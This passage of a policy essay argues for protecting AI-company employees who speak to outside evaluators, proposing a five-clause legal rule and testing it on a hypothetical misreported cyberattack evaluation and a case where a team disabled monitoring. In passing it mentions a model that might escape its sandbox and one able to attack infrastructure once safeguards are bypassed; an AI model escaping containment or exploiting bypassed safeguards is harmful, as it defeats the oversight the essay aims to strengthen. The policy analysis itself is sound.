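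An AI office would also need staff with security clearances, because some developers work for the military. The Federation of American Scientists' *Would-Be NSA Whistleblower Can’t Get Congress’ Attention* shows how an official channel for secrets can fail. Russell Tice, a former National Security Agency employee, tried to tell the congressional intelligence committees about what he called "probable illegal conduct" by the agency. The Senate committee's chairman didn't respond. House staff met him, but in 2006 the agency told Tice that the members and staff of both committees weren't cleared to hear about the programmes involved. The AI office's staff should have the necessary clearances before anyone contacts them, so that the organisation under suspicion can't decide who may hear the report.

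Ganz and Koch also want deadlines, and cite the European Union's rule that authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. That would be too slow for an engineer who thinks a model will escape its sandbox next week. The office would need to sort urgent reports within a day or so and be able to reach someone who can delay the test.

Such an office would have less to do if there were few rules to enforce. In a letter that Transparency International U.S. (2025) published, whistleblower groups opposed any deal that gave up state AI laws in exchange for federal whistleblower protection. They argued that such a deal would make employees less able to trust that anyone would act on their reports.

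### A rule for talking to an evaluator

A government office doesn't help an auditor find out where to look. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, asks companies to let evaluators have candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. It also asks companies not to sue or otherwise retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. But its five conditions don't mention protecting the employees in those conversations, who usually have more to lose than the evaluators.

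A legislature could leave these employees unprotected, as American laws mostly do now, or add every safety group to the list of protected recipients. The first choice makes candour dangerous, and the second would let an employee give secrets to any organisation that called itself an evaluator. A narrower rule could cover only evaluators and auditors with a formal role at the company:

1. Anyone who works or has worked for a developer, including a contractor, may answer questions from an evaluator or auditor that the developer has let in or the law requires. She may also volunteer information about a serious danger or a broken safety promise.
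2. The rule protects her if someone with her knowledge could reasonably have believed what she said, even if she was wrong and even if talking to evaluators is part of her job.
3. The evaluator must have a legal duty to keep the developer's secrets, and must offer staff a private way to talk. The developer may not listen in or try to find out who used it.
4. She may explain whatever the evaluator needs to understand the problem, and show it relevant documents that her job already lets her open. She may not hand over model weights, source code, passwords, or working instructions for a weapon or an attack. If the evaluator needs those, it must ask the developer.
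5. The developer may punish anyone who goes beyond these limits, knowingly lies, or takes its secrets elsewhere. If it knows or suspects that the person has talked to an evaluator, it must give its reasons in writing. In court, it must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated anyone else the same way.

If insiders have the right to volunteer information, a developer cannot avoid a subject by leaving it out of the evaluator's assignment. An engineer could mention the missing weapons test to an evaluator who came to study something else.

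The second clause mentions her job to address what Ganz and Koch call "duty speech". Safety researchers raise problems as part of their ordinary work, so an employer might argue that they were only doing their jobs, not whistleblowing. Without this clause, the rule could fail to protect the people evaluators talk to most.

Other industries already share secrets with private auditors. Wilson and colleagues cite a US workplace safety rule on highly hazardous chemicals, which requires employers to make trade secrets available for compliance audits and accident investigations. Employers can ask anyone who receives these secrets to sign a confidentiality agreement.

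The rule's main drawback is that developers might let fewer evaluators in. Beri and Baker warn that companies could use a very generous whistleblower programme as a reason to resist audits, and a protected channel to an evaluator might have the same effect. The rule would therefore work best where the law requires audits, as Illinois will from 2028. Where access is voluntary, legislators would have to weigh the benefit of franker conversations against the risk that fewer take place.

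### An easy case and a disputed one

Bullock and Arnold describe a company whose internal tests show that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks if someone bypasses its safeguards. The company releases the model with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results in public. In their example, an employee tells the government. Suppose instead that an evaluator inside the company asks the employee whether the public statement matches the results. She says no and shows the evaluator the test report. The company then fires her for disclosing confidential information.

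She would win easily under the rule. The company had let the evaluator in, she had good grounds for her answer, and her job allowed her to open the report. The rule protects what the company said it dismissed her for. If she had also handed over the prompts that make the model attack a power grid, the company could punish her for that, as long as it would have punished anyone else who shared them.

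The disputed case is invented, but it resembles the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026. A researcher is his company's official contact for an evaluator investigating an accident. He tells the evaluator that a team switched off its monitoring to meet a deadline. To explain why nobody noticed, he also describes a secret training method. He does this on his personal phone, using disappearing messages, although the evaluator had offered him a private channel. The company dismisses him for mishandling secrets.

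The rule clearly protects what he said about the monitoring, even though talking to the evaluator was his job. It is less clear whether the rule protects his explanation of the training method. He didn't hand over any code, so he stayed within the fourth clause if the evaluator needed the explanation. The evaluator could testify about whether it was needed, and that testimony would matter a great deal because the messages are gone.

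His use of the phone isn't protected, because he had a private channel and ignored it. The company may punish him for that, but it has to show that it would have dismissed anyone else who did the same. If its records show that twelve other employees discussed secret work with suppliers in self-deleting messages that year, and all received a warning, the company could warn him too, but it would probably lose the case over his dismissal. If it had dismissed all twelve, it would probably win.

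Suppose he had instead sent the same messages to a friend at a safety group that had no role at the company. The rule wouldn't protect him, even if the friend was just as trustworthy as the evaluator and understood the problem better. That would be harsh if he had acted in good faith. But if the rule covered disclosures to anyone an employee considered trustworthy, a company would find it very hard to punish someone who gave its secrets to a rival and claimed to have trusted the recipient.
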